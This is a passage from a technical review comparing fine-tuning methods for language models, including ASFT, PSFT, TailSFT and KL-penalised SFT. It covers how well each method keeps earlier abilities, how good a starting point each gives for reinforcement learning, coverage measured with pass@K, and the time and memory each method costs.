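Of SFT, DFT and ASFT, only ASFT improved every model's performance on medical questions. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring retention. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, gained almost nothing from ASFT, GRPO or DAPO, so it had little to learn, and ASFT's advantage over SFT and DFT was that it didn't make the model worse.

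Fine-tuning could harm other abilities besides a model's medical knowledge. The paper does not test programming after medical training, for example, or instruction-following or refusals after any training. It acknowledges that it has not systematically analysed which capabilities or behaviours a model may lose with ASFT. Its results support ASFT as a better way to learn from a given dataset, but do not show whether it protects unrelated abilities.

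### Noise, chance scores and the choice of checkpoint

Some differences in the ASFT paper's tables are smaller than the apparent noise. The average for LLaMA-2-7B trained with DFT on 10,000 medical examples is 29.19 in one table and 25.97 in another. For iw-SFT, the two averages are 36.34 and 33.04. The paper doesn't explain these discrepancies of more than three points. SFT improved the model by only two points, so the order of SFT, iw-SFT and the untrained model is uncertain. ASFT's 8.7-point lead over SFT is probably real.

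Several of LLaMA-2-7B's scores are also close to chance. For such a weak model, learning the expected answer format can matter as much as medical knowledge. Format may also have affected the larger models. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B scored almost nine points lower than Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, but it probably didn't have less medical knowledge. If it was answering in the wrong format, the gains of 12 to 13 points from SFT and ASFT are weak evidence of medical learning.

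The PSFT comparison has a different weakness, which is how Zhu and colleagues chose the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to compare. They picked the ones that did best at mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these came after 700 steps of SFT, 900 of SFT with a KL penalty and 1,300 of PSFT. At those points, the SFT model had seen the data about four times and the PSFT model about seven.

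PSFT's extra training doesn't give it an advantage on retention, since longer training usually does more damage. But selecting checkpoints by mathematics score alone may make SFT look worse than it needs to. An earlier SFT checkpoint might have kept much more instruction-following for a small loss in mathematics, but it would not have been selected. The PSFT checkpoint chosen by the same rule kept nearly all of its IFEval score, which is a practical advantage for a developer who doesn't test old abilities during training.

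Nearly all of these results come from models released between 2023 and 2025. The exception is Palmyra x6, for which Du and colleagues published no comparison with SFT. Newer models have usually had more elaborate training before fine-tuning, so they may have more abilities to lose, and we don't know how well the older results apply to them.

### Results from other groups

Other groups began using PSFT and ASFT as baselines in 2026, and their results only partly reproduce the reported gains. The most detailed comparison is in *GFT*, which proposes training on a mixture of expert answers, answers from a larger model and the model's own attempts. The baselines were trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, which also supplied ASFT's mathematics data. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores on six mathematics tests.

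| Model | Before | SFT | DFT | PSFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 43.9 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.6 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 36.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 40.4 | 36.7 |

ASFT beat SFT by five points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell more than three points behind it on each of the other two models. On LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, ASFT averaged 34.0 and SFT 34.4, both below the 36.0 the model scored before training. DFT was more dependable here, beating SFT on all three models in the table. These results contradict the claim in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that ASFT consistently outperforms both SFT and DFT.

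Much of ASFT's deficit on the smallest model comes from TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables, on which it scored 65.1 against 79.3 for SFT. The model scored only 24.6 before fine-tuning, so doing well required a large change in behaviour, which an anchor restricts. On DeepSeekMath-7B, ASFT barely changed the average score. A weaker anchor might have done better on both models. Researchers also tend to tune the method they are proposing more carefully than the methods they compare it with, so the figures may understate what ASFT can do. But a method that needs retuning for each model is less attractive than one that works at its published settings.

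PSFT scored within half a point of SFT on the two larger models and 2.9 points below it on the smallest, which is roughly what Zhu and colleagues claim for the target skill. The table contains only math tests, so we can't use it to test their more important claim, which is about retention.

The diagnosis behind ASFT has stronger independent support. *PriFT* (2026) compares models trained with DFT and SFT and finds that DFT moves further from the pretrained model. DFT pushed the probabilities of tokens that were already likely under the pretrained model towards 1, and lowered those of unlikely tokens more than SFT did. The paper attributes this to DFT's loss weights, which are computed from the model as it changes during training, and recommends computing them from the frozen pretrained model. ASFT instead keeps the changing weights and adds a penalty.

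*Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that ASFT's anchor does not prevent all avoidable damage. The paper's method, SPACE, uses the structure of the original weights to correct the weight changes after fine-tuning. This correction improved overall results inside and outside the training subject for models trained with DFT, ASFT and RPSFT, a method that restricts weight changes during training.

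### How much a lower learning rate achieves

The most serious alternative explanation for PSFT's retention of earlier abilities is that it trains the model more gently, as a lower learning rate would. As described in the section on clipping, cutting the SFT learning rate to a quarter recovered most of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's lost IFEval score. It also raised the TruthfulQA score from 63.14 to 66.54, close to the 66.63 that PSFT reached at its higher learning rate, so gentler training without clipping can account for nearly all of PSFT's advantage over SFT on that test.

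In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained models with SFT at many learning rates and batch sizes, always for two passes through the data. They measured nine kinds of earlier ability, including programming, instruction-following and the refusal of harmful requests. Settings with nearly the same gain on the new task often differed greatly in how much the model forgot.

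In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained to choose software tools and fill in their arguments. The training settings that gave the best score on this task caused severe forgetting. A lower learning rate and a smaller batch reduced the score by 1.03 points but kept 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference is one question.

They also revisited Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which SFT on MMLU caused severe forgetting in a Llama model. With different settings, SFT gained more on MMLU than in the original run, matched GRPO on that benchmark and caused essentially no forgetting. This weakens the argument that SFT causes forgetting because its training answers come from outside the model, as well as the case for any new loss tested only against SFT at a high learning rate.

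In another experiment, a model was trained on science questions and then on tool use. After one SFT run, it scored 64.26 per cent on tool use but had lost much of its ability to answer science questions. Changing only the learning rate and batch size of the second stage let the model learn tool use and keep that ability.

Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing the settings that give either the highest sum of new-task accuracy and average accuracy on earlier tasks, or the best new-task score within a fixed limit on forgetting. With either rule, SFT was competitive with Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a slowly updated copy of itself that can see the example answer. SDFT was less sensitive to the settings, but it too could forget severely when the researchers chose settings for the new task alone.

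Joshi and colleagues credit *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) with the closest earlier result. They summarise it as finding that smaller learning rates can reduce the damage to general abilities while keeping comparable performance on the new task. Wang and colleagues' iGSM runs fit the same pattern.

Fine-tuning can still cause substantial forgetting in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with the models they came from and finds an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities. Qwen3-8B, for example, acknowledged 99.6 per cent of questions that weren't about food before it was trained on nutrition, and 10.7 per cent afterwards. A lower learning rate might have prevented some of this loss, but only if someone had tested for it before choosing the training recipe.

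The learning rate is less likely to explain ASFT's results. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared ASFT with SFT and DFT on LLaMA-2-7B with 10,000 medical examples, using six learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and batch sizes from 32 to 256. ASFT scored higher than both in every setting, though the comparison covers one small model and measures only medical accuracy.

### A better-tuned KL penalty

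SFT with a KL penalty was a poor baseline in both main papers (see the section on KL anchors). In the ASFT experiments, models trained with it failed to learn medicine, but in mathematics they performed about the same as those trained with plain SFT, scoring 16.8, 18.6 and 19.2 per cent for the three data sizes. These uneven results suggest that the KL coefficient needs tuning for each task.

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) did that tuning and got much better results. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines, using 1,000 examples per task and seven random seeds. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They penalised KL(model‖base)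 and, in some runs, mixed in ordinary web text in place of the unpublished pretraining data.

In the next table, forgetting is the average drop in score on six general tests. Gain is the improvement in BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer. The models scored about 81 before training. All figures are averages over the four model sizes.

| KL coefficient | Forgetting, no replay | Gain, no replay | Forgetting, with replay | Gain, with replay |
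|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The replay columns use one web passage for each training example. With a coefficient of 0.001, the model learned the new tasks as well as under plain SFT and lost less than a fifth as much general ability. Using three passages per example further reduced the drop in general ability, to 2.0 points. With a coefficient of 0.01, forgetting disappeared even when replay contributed little, but the model lost more than a quarter of the gain on the new tasks.

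In the runs without replay, Riemer and colleagues computed the penalty only on the new task's text, and a coefficient of 0.01 still removed over 90 per cent of the forgetting. This counts against one explanation for the weak baseline of Zhu and colleagues, that a penalty computed this way can't protect other abilities. LoRA may have helped by restricting how the weights can change, although forgetting was still severe with LoRA and no penalty.

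The penalty in Zhu and colleagues' baseline must have been far weaker in effect than its coefficient of 0.5 suggests, so too high a coefficient doesn't explain the weak baseline either. Their model learned mathematics nearly as well as under plain SFT and forgot about as much, whereas in the runs of Riemer and colleagues a coefficient of 0.1 was enough to stop most learning and all forgetting. One possible reason is that programs differ in whether they sum the divergence over an answer's tokens or average it, which can change the penalty's strength several hundredfold. Zhu and colleagues tried no other coefficient. Testing a range would have revealed the problem, and PSFT's advantage over a well-tuned penalty remains unknown.

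Riemer and colleagues chose a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ after preliminary runs with the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size. Without replay or a penalty, forgetting rose steadily with size, from 9.3 points in the smallest model to 20.9 in the largest. They present this as a warning that large models forget more during fine-tuning. A rate chosen for a small model may also be too high for a large one, which could also explain why SFT severely degraded Qwen2.5-72B in the ASFT experiments.

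## Whether a constrained model is a better start for reinforcement learning

Developers often follow SFT with RL, and the model that scores best after SFT may not score best after RL. RL can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. The argument for constraining SFT is that ordinary SFT concentrates probability on a few continuations, so some correct answers become too rare to appear during RL. Constrained SFT would keep more of them likely enough to be sampled, so the model may score lower at first but higher after RL.

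GRPO scores the K answers in a group relative to one another, so a group in which every answer is wrong contributes nothing to the gradient. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For groups of eight, this chance is 57 per cent at p = 0.1, 8 per cent at p = 0.01 and under 1 per cent at p = 0.001.

A more accurate model can therefore be a worse start for RL. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, while another solves each 40 per cent of the time. The first model is more accurate, at 50 per cent against 40, but each of its groups of eight answers to a problem is all right or all wrong, so there are no differences within a group for RL to learn from. About 98 per cent of the second model's groups contain both right and wrong answers.

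### PSFT followed by RL

Zhu and colleagues continued training their SFT and PSFT models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clip. Every run lasted 100 steps on mathematics problems, with 256 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives average scores before and after RL.

| Model and first stage | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Other abilities, before | Other abilities, after |
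|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT | 47.99 | 52.40 | 57.90 | 59.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PSFT | 46.98 | 53.31 | 61.26 | 64.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT | 36.80 | 40.53 | 50.49 | 53.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PSFT | 35.93 | 41.77 | 59.25 | 61.96 |

In mathematics, PSFT starts reinforcement learning about one point behind SFT on both models and finishes about one point ahead, with a lead on all six tests. This reversal is expected from the argument, but the leads are small. On Llama, PSFT leads by 0.21 points on AIME-24, or two correct answers in 960, and a single test, Minerva, accounts for 60 per cent of the average lead. Zhu and colleagues report one run from each starting model and chose each run's checkpoint by its mathematics score.

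Most of PSFT's larger lead on other abilities existed before RL began. It grew from 3.4 to 4.2 points for Qwen and stayed at 8.8 for Llama. RL did not repair the damage SFT did to instruction-following. On IFEval, the SFT version of Llama went from 33.45 to 31.85 during RL, while the PSFT version went from 69.75 to 71.02. These results are a good reason to protect earlier abilities during SFT, but they have little to do with exploration.

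The vision-language experiment includes a control model that had no fine-tuning before RL. After RL on geometry problems with diagrams, this model averaged 54.3 on three tests of mathematics with images, compared with 54.9 for the model that started from SFT and 55.6 for the one that started from PSFT. On MMMU-Pro, the same three models scored 28.6, 19.6 and 26.1. Compared with RL alone, PSFT followed by RL therefore scored slightly higher on the mathematics tests but 2.5 points lower on MMMU-Pro, where SFT followed by RL scored 9 points lower.

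Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to entropy, which was higher in the PSFT models at the start of RL and stayed higher throughout. These models improved slowly at first and then quickly. But the researchers didn't run RL from the SFT model trained at a lower learning rate, which had kept most of its instruction-following ability, so gentler training could also explain the gains.

### PSFT followed by preference training

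Zhu and colleagues also took their Qwen3-4B-Base models fine-tuned on UltraFeedback and trained them for one epoch with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives win rates in per cent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for answer length.

| First stage | AlpacaEval 2, before | AlpacaEval 2, after | Arena-Hard, before | Arena-Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
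| SFT, five epochs | 12.24 | 16.96 | 17.9 | 26.5 |
| PSFT, ten epochs | 11.95 | 19.26 | 17.4 | 30.2 |
| PSFT, five epochs | 11.79 | 23.29 | 11.4 | 36.4 |

These differences are much larger than those after RL. On Arena-Hard, the five-epoch PSFT model started 6.5 points behind SFT and finished 9.9 ahead.

The sampling argument can't explain this, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers rather than on answers the model samples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that SFT had already made the preferred answers very likely and the rejected ones unlikely, so the model had less left to learn from the contrast between them during DPO.

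The longer PSFT run supports an explanation of this kind. It had the same clip and learning rate as the shorter run but gained only 7.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.5. The amount of training before DPO therefore matters, whatever the constraint. The clip may still contribute something, since the ten-epoch PSFT model started level with SFT and gained more than SFT's 4.7 points. A shorter or gentler SFT run might have done as well, but the comparison includes neither such a run nor one that applies DPO directly to the base model.

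### ASFT followed by DAPO

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a similar test on medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B.

| First stage | Before DAPO | After DAPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.38 | 42.25 | 10.87 |
| SFT | 33.44 | 40.24 | 6.80 |
| ASFT | 42.03 | 44.10 | 2.07 |

ASFT followed by DAPO gave the highest score, but its lead over SFT developed differently from PSFT's. ASFT was already 8.6 points ahead of SFT before RL, and RL more than halved that lead. ASFT's early advantage therefore partly survived RL, but the experiment doesn't test whether a constrained model can start behind SFT and finish ahead.

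SFT made the model a worse start for reinforcement learning than no fine-tuning, by two points. ASFT's advantage over DAPO alone is about the same size. Both gaps are smaller than the unexplained differences of more than three points between the paper's own tables.

Multiple-choice questions are also a weak test of whether RL can find correct answers. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 90 per cent chance of picking the right one at least once in eight tries. Correct answers would be scarce only if the model had become so confident in a wrong option that it rarely chose another.

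### Coverage and pass@K

Malladi and colleagues designed their method, TailSFT, specifically to prepare a model for RL. Their goal is coverage, which they define by comparing the model with the source of the training answers. For a number N, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = share of the source's answers for which (source probability / model probability) ≥ N

A lower value is better. If the source gives an answer with probability 0.2 and the model gives it with probability 0.001, the ratio is 200, so the model covers the answer at N = 1,000 but not at N = 100.

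Malladi and colleagues cite a result from *The Coverage Principle* (Fan Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) that relates N to K, the number of samples from which the best is chosen. If Cov_N is at most one half and K is at least 2N log(1/ε), the expected reward of the best sample is at most Cov_N + ε below the source's. For N = 100 and ε = 0.05, this condition requires about 600 samples.

Nobody knows the source's true probabilities, so Malladi and colleagues measure pass@K in their experiments. This is the average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the model's probability of solving a problem in one attempt. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

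Ordinary SFT can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@16. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B, an open base model, on four datasets. Pass@16 was lower after SFT than in the base model in 11 of the 17 comparisons that include a base score. After training on the programming dataset Magicoder, pass@1 on CruxEval-I, which asks for an input that produces a given output, rose from 25.7 to 28.5 per cent, while pass@16 fell from 70.5 to 59.8 per cent. The second step of the argument therefore often holds, though several of the drops in pass@16 were within the noise.

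### The stopping rule and its theorem

In theory, TailSFT stops training on an answer once its probability reaches β times its starting value, but in practice it skips the answers in each batch whose loss has fallen the most. In the main runs, it skips either a quarter of each batch throughout training or a share that rises from zero to half.

Malladi and colleagues prove that, with the best β, this rule covers at least as much as plain SFT or a fixed probability threshold, and sometimes more. The theorem makes the strong assumption that the ideal model is the starting model with every wrong answer removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Under this assumption, the starting model already ranks the correct answers properly, and its only fault is that it also produces wrong ones.

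An example that is not in the paper shows what the theorem measures. Suppose A, B and C are all correct and the training sample contains A and B equally often.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Ideal model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After SFT | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| After TailSFT, β = 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

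At N = 4, SFT does not cover C, so its coverage profile is 0.2. TailSFT covers all three answers, so its coverage profile is 0, the best possible value. The starting model's coverage profile is also 0. In this regime the proof sets β = 1, which means no training.

After SFT the model in this example is also right every time, while TailSFT leaves it wrong a third of the time. If any correct answer earned the reward, RL could not improve the SFT model. The theorem is thus about keeping many different correct answers rather than being able to find one. Variety may help on other prompts where only C would work, but the theorem can't establish this because it considers a single distribution and no prompts. It also doesn't apply to fine-tuning that teaches facts or skills the starting model lacks.

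### A graph task with two rules

Malladi and colleagues illustrate the connection to prompts with a small network trained to find routes through layered graphs, each with exactly eight valid routes. They pretrained the network on random valid routes. For SFT, they used one particular route per graph, chosen by one of two opposite rules, and a hard-to-learn property of the graph determined which rule applied. Only the route chosen by the applicable rule earned a reward.

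SFT had the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but TailSFT and two simpler filters had substantially higher pass@8. According to Malladi and colleagues, the model settled on the more common rule under SFT but retained both rules with filtering.

Under this account, SFT loses coverage here only if the model becomes more certain than the data justify, as a rough calculation shows. Given how the task is built, the common rule should govern about three quarters of the graphs. A model that always followed that rule would have a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 75 per cent. A model that couldn't tell the graphs apart but used the two rules in their true proportions, which is what the SFT loss rewards, would have a pass@1 of 63 per cent and a pass@8 of 97 per cent.

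### TailSFT on OLMo-3 7B

Malladi and colleagues compared SFT and TailSFT on 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of them, and in ten the 95 per cent interval for the gain was entirely above zero. The largest gain, 16.8 points, came after training on BigCode, a programming dataset, and testing on CruxEval-O, which measures how well models predict a program's output. Changes in pass@1 were mixed.

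In the three cases without a gain, pass@16 hardly changed on OMEGA-500 and, after training on OpenCodeInstruct, fell by 1.1 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.7 on HumanEval+. The HumanEval+ drop is larger than sampling noise would explain. Plain SFT had raised pass@16 on that benchmark by 6.7 points, so there was no loss to prevent.

Malladi and colleagues offer a way to predict such cases. On problems that the base model solves sometimes but not always, they divide the estimated coverage that SFT loses by the estimated coverage it gains. In all 11 combinations with a ratio above 1, TailSFT improved coverage or left it essentially unchanged. This result is partly automatic, because a poor SFT run raises the ratio and is also easier for TailSFT to beat.

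The SFT runs may have been poor for this purpose. For BigCode and Magicoder, which account for ten of the 18 combinations, the main comparison uses a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for TailSFT. The appendix gives results for other rates on MBPP+, a programming test.

| Training data and method | Learning rate | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, SFT in main comparison | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 53.0 | 74.7 |
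| BigCode, SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 52.6 | 76.7 |
| BigCode, SFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.5 | 79.5 |
| BigCode, TailSFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 51.4 | 78.8 |
| Magicoder, SFT in main comparison | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.4 | 75.3 |
| Magicoder, SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.0 | 75.1 |
| Magicoder, SFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 53.1 | 80.7 |
| Magicoder, TailSFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54.6 | 78.7 |

At equal learning rates, filtering still helped, by 2.1 points on BigCode and 3.5 on Magicoder. But SFT at the lowest learning rate had higher pass@16 than TailSFT on both datasets, though its pass@1 was lower. Its pass@16 was also above the base model's 75.9, so SFT doesn't always narrow what a model can produce.

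The learning rates also differed in the comparison that produced the 16.8-point gain. Skipping only one answer in eight at the lower rate brought 15.5 of those points, so the rate probably caused much of the improvement. TailSFT's average gain was 1.3 points in the eight combinations where both methods had the same rate, compared with 5.5 in the other ten. The three combinations without a gain were all among the eight with equal rates.

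### What happens after RL

Malladi and colleagues then ran GRPO from the SFT and TailSFT models of the main comparison, with four answers per prompt and no KL penalty. In all five pairs, the model that started from TailSFT finished with higher pass@1, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In mathematics, it scored 60.3 per cent on the hardest level of MATH-500, compared with 57.7 per cent for the model that started from SFT, and 15.6 per cent on AIME, compared with 14.4 per cent.

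The programming results fit the coverage argument remarkably well. The next table lists the six starting models in order of pass@16 on MBPP+.

| Starting model | pass@1, before | pass@16, before | pass@1, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, SFT | 53.0 | 74.7 | 69.6 |
| Magicoder, SFT | 55.4 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
| Magicoder, TailSFT | 54.6 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| BigCode, TailSFT | 51.4 | 78.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, SFT | 58.3 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
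| OpenCodeInstruct, TailSFT | 55.8 | 82.4 | 76.3 |

On each dataset, TailSFT had lower pass@1 before RL but higher pass@1 after it. The six models rank in exactly the same order by pass@16 before RL as by pass@1 after RL, whereas pass@1 before RL predicts pass@1 after RL poorly. Malladi and colleagues also cite *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2026), which likewise found that pass@K at large K predicts results after RL better than the SFT score does.

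If pass@16 before RL determines how well a model does after it, the low-rate SFT models, at 79.5 and 80.7 per cent, should end up above the TailSFT models trained on the same data. The published GRPO runs don't include those SFT models. The only programming comparison with equal learning rates is on OpenCodeInstruct, where TailSFT led by 1.2 points in pass@16 before RL, which could be noise, and by 1.6 points in pass@1 afterwards. The published error ranges don't settle the matter, because they come from sampling each trained model three times, not from repeating the training.

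In mathematics, RL can also raise coverage above its starting level. It raised the SFT model's pass@16 on AIME from 15.2 to 32.8 per cent, so the model learned to solve problems that it had almost never solved before. Malladi and colleagues expect some transfer of this kind from easier prompts to harder ones. Such transfer weakens the first step of the argument, because RL needs correct answers to only some of the prompts.

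### Filtering answers compared with clipping tokens

TailSFT and PSFT both stop pushing on material that the model has learned quickly, but they differ in two ways that matter for coverage.

PSFT's clip applies to single tokens, while TailSFT keeps or skips whole answers. Consider a 100-token answer in which training has raised 99 tokens from a probability of 0.5 to 0.99, while one token remains at 0.001. The model would produce this answer about once in 2,700 attempts. The answer's average loss has fallen a great deal, so TailSFT would probably skip it and leave the unlikely token at 0.001. PSFT would keep raising that token's probability, because it has hardly risen so far. TailSFT has the advantage when all of an answer's tokens are already likely, because it can stop raising their probabilities further, whereas PSFT's clip has no effect on very likely tokens.

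The two methods also differ in which model they compare against. PSFT uses a copy that it keeps updating, so its protection should fade with longer training. TailSFT always uses the starting model, and it leaves out answers that have improved more than most until the others catch up. TailSFT should therefore protect coverage for longer, although no published experiment compares the two methods before RL.

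### Entropy or coverage

Zhu and colleagues attribute the later gains to entropy, and Malladi and colleagues attribute them to coverage. These two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over a hundred answers, one of them correct, and another gives 0.3 to the correct answer and 0.7 to a single wrong one. The first has an entropy of 4.6 and a pass@16 of 15 per cent. The second is clearly the better start for RL because its pass@16 is 99.7 per cent, even though its entropy is 0.6.

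Coverage is the more plausible cause, because RL needs correct answers and entropy also counts variety among wrong ones. But the experiments don't show which is responsible. Zhu and colleagues track entropy but don't report pass@K for large K, Malladi and colleagues report pass@K and training loss but not entropy, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports neither entropy nor pass@K for its RL runs. PSFT may well have preserved coverage along with entropy.

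Existing checkpoints would allow a more direct test of whether entropy or coverage explains PSFT's advantage. Zhu and colleagues note that the PSFT model they selected had an entropy of about 0.3, as did the SFT model between steps 300 and 520, but they started RL from the SFT model at step 700, after its entropy had fallen further. If entropy is the cause, starting RL from an SFT checkpoint between steps 300 and 520 should remove most of PSFT's advantage. If coverage is the cause, pass@16 before RL should predict the result even between models with equal entropy. Adding SFT at a low learning rate to both comparisons would show whether either a clip or a filter is necessary.

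## What the constraints cost

Lowering the learning rate of plain SFT adds no work to a training step, but constrained methods usually need extra computation and sometimes a second model in memory. They often learn more slowly, and they add settings that a developer has to tune.

### Time and memory

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares the cost of several methods on LLaMA-2-7B. The accuracies are averages over three medical tests after training on 10,000 examples.

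| Method | Hours | Memory, GB | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.524 | 38.96 | 33.04 |
| DFT | 0.521 | 38.90 | 25.97 |
| ASFT | 0.648 | 88.02 | 42.03 |
| ASFT with LoRA | 0.594 | 40.70 | 39.45 |
| iw-SFT | 8.287 | 100.05 | 33.04 |
| DAPO | 21.595 | 488.26 | 42.25 |
| GRPO | 51.24 | 483.98 | 32.53 |

ASFT took 23.7 per cent longer than SFT, which is about what its extra forward pass through the reference model should add. An SFT training step has a forward pass, which computes the probabilities, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes roughly twice as long. Another forward pass should therefore add about a third to the time, or a quarter if the software already repeats the first one during the backward pass to save memory.

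By the same reasoning, iw-SFT should take about as long as ASFT, since it also needs a reference model's probabilities. But it took nearly sixteen times as long as SFT, probably more because of the implementation than the method. DAPO took 33 times as long as ASFT and scored 0.2 points higher.

The memory figures are harder to interpret. The paper reports timing every method on a single A100 GPU, but the largest A100 has 80 GB, less than the 88 GB listed for ASFT. The SFT figure looks too low, because the weights, gradients and Adam's two running averages for 6.7 billion parameters already need about 54 GB at two bytes per value. The runs may have split or compressed some of this data.

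A frozen second copy of the model needs no gradients or running averages, so it should add only 13.5 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 27 GB at four, but the reported increase is 49 GB. ASFT therefore doesn't have to double memory use, although the paper suggests that it does, and more memory-efficient code could probably reduce the increase.

Only the training loss uses the reference model, so inference, the use of the finished model, does not require it in memory. The paper also states that inference requires both models in memory, which is a mistake.

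### One set of weights for two models

LoRA can avoid the second copy. In a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and learns two thin matrices, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, which hold 65,536 numbers in total. The fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of W.

Since W never changes, leaving out BA gives back the reference model exactly. Each training step can therefore use the same large weights for both the reference model and the model being trained.

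1. Run the text through the model without BA to get the reference probabilities.
2. Run it again with BA to get the current probabilities.
3. Compute the ASFT loss from both and update only A and B.

With LoRA, ASFT used 40.70 GB and took 13.4 per cent longer than full SFT. The paper's limitations section gives the overhead as 7.3 per cent, which doesn't match its table. This version raised accuracy from the untrained model's 31.38 to 39.45, about three quarters of the gain from full ASFT. The paper describes 39.45 as 93.9 per cent of full ASFT's accuracy, which doesn't account for the untrained model's score.

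The comparison with full SFT understates the anchor's overhead. LoRA saves memory with or without an anchor, because the frozen weights need no gradients or running averages. The table has no run of plain SFT with LoRA, so it doesn't show how much overhead the anchor adds in this set-up, or how much it adds to accuracy.

LoRA also needs its own learning rate. In the documentation for the ASFT code, Zhu and colleagues (not the group behind PSFT) list results for several rates. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rate for full fine-tuning, the LoRA version averaged 32.69 per cent, barely above the untrained model. The 39.45 per cent average came at 5 × 10⁻⁴, the highest rate listed, so a higher rate might have done better.

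### Storing probabilities in place of a second model

Because the reference model and the training text stay fixed, a developer can run the reference model over the text once and store its output. The exact KL term requires a stored probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 10,000 examples of up to 512 tokens could take about 330 GB at two bytes per number. A penalty that uses only the target token's probability would need about 20 MB at four bytes per number. The SFT loss in TorchRL has an optional penalty of this kind. According to PyTorch, the penalty uses reference log-probabilities supplied with the data, so the loss itself needs no second model.

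The difference is much larger for Palmyra x6. Its vocabulary has 154,880 tokens and its training examples can be 65,536 tokens long, so the full reference distributions for one example could take 20 GB. The target-token estimate needs only one stored number per token, which is a practical argument for using it even though it tends to stall learning on improbable tokens. Du and colleagues nevertheless load a second frozen copy of the model, which they could have avoided by storing those numbers beforehand. At two bytes per parameter, the copy takes about 1.5 TB, or a sixth of the combined memory of the 64 H200 GPUs in the final run.

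PSFT needs no second model during its updates either, although its formula refers to an old policy. The old policy is the current model before its first update on a batch, so one forward pass at that point gives the old probability of every target token, and these can be stored for use during the updates. In the mathematics runs of Zhu and colleagues, a batch held 256 examples of up to about 10,000 tokens, so the stored probabilities would take at most about 10 MB. The extra pass should add a quarter to a third to the training time, as in ASFT. Zhu and colleagues report neither time nor memory, but they note that existing RL software can run PSFT with few changes, using the examples in place of the model's own answers and giving every token the same advantage.

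Anchored Learning uses the most compute of the supervised methods described here, apart from the slow iw-SFT run. It needs a finished SFT model before it starts, and its default schedule makes 25 passes through the data. Wang and colleagues put its training time and memory at about 1.5 to 2 times those of SFT, but don't say whether this includes the initial SFT run. It probably doesn't, because the forward passes that build each anchor could account for most of the increase. If the initial run is excluded and both stages make the same number of passes, the total time is about 2.5 to 3 times that of SFT.

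| Method | What it needs beyond SFT |
|---|---|
| DFT, TrSFT | nothing |
| TailSFT | one starting loss per answer, computed once |
| Soft limit on early tokens | one reference probability per target token, computed once |
| PSFT | one old probability per target token, computed for each batch |
| ASFT with exact KL | the reference model's full distribution at every position |
| Anchored Learning | a finished SFT model, and full distributions from it and from the model at the start of each round |

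### Slower learning

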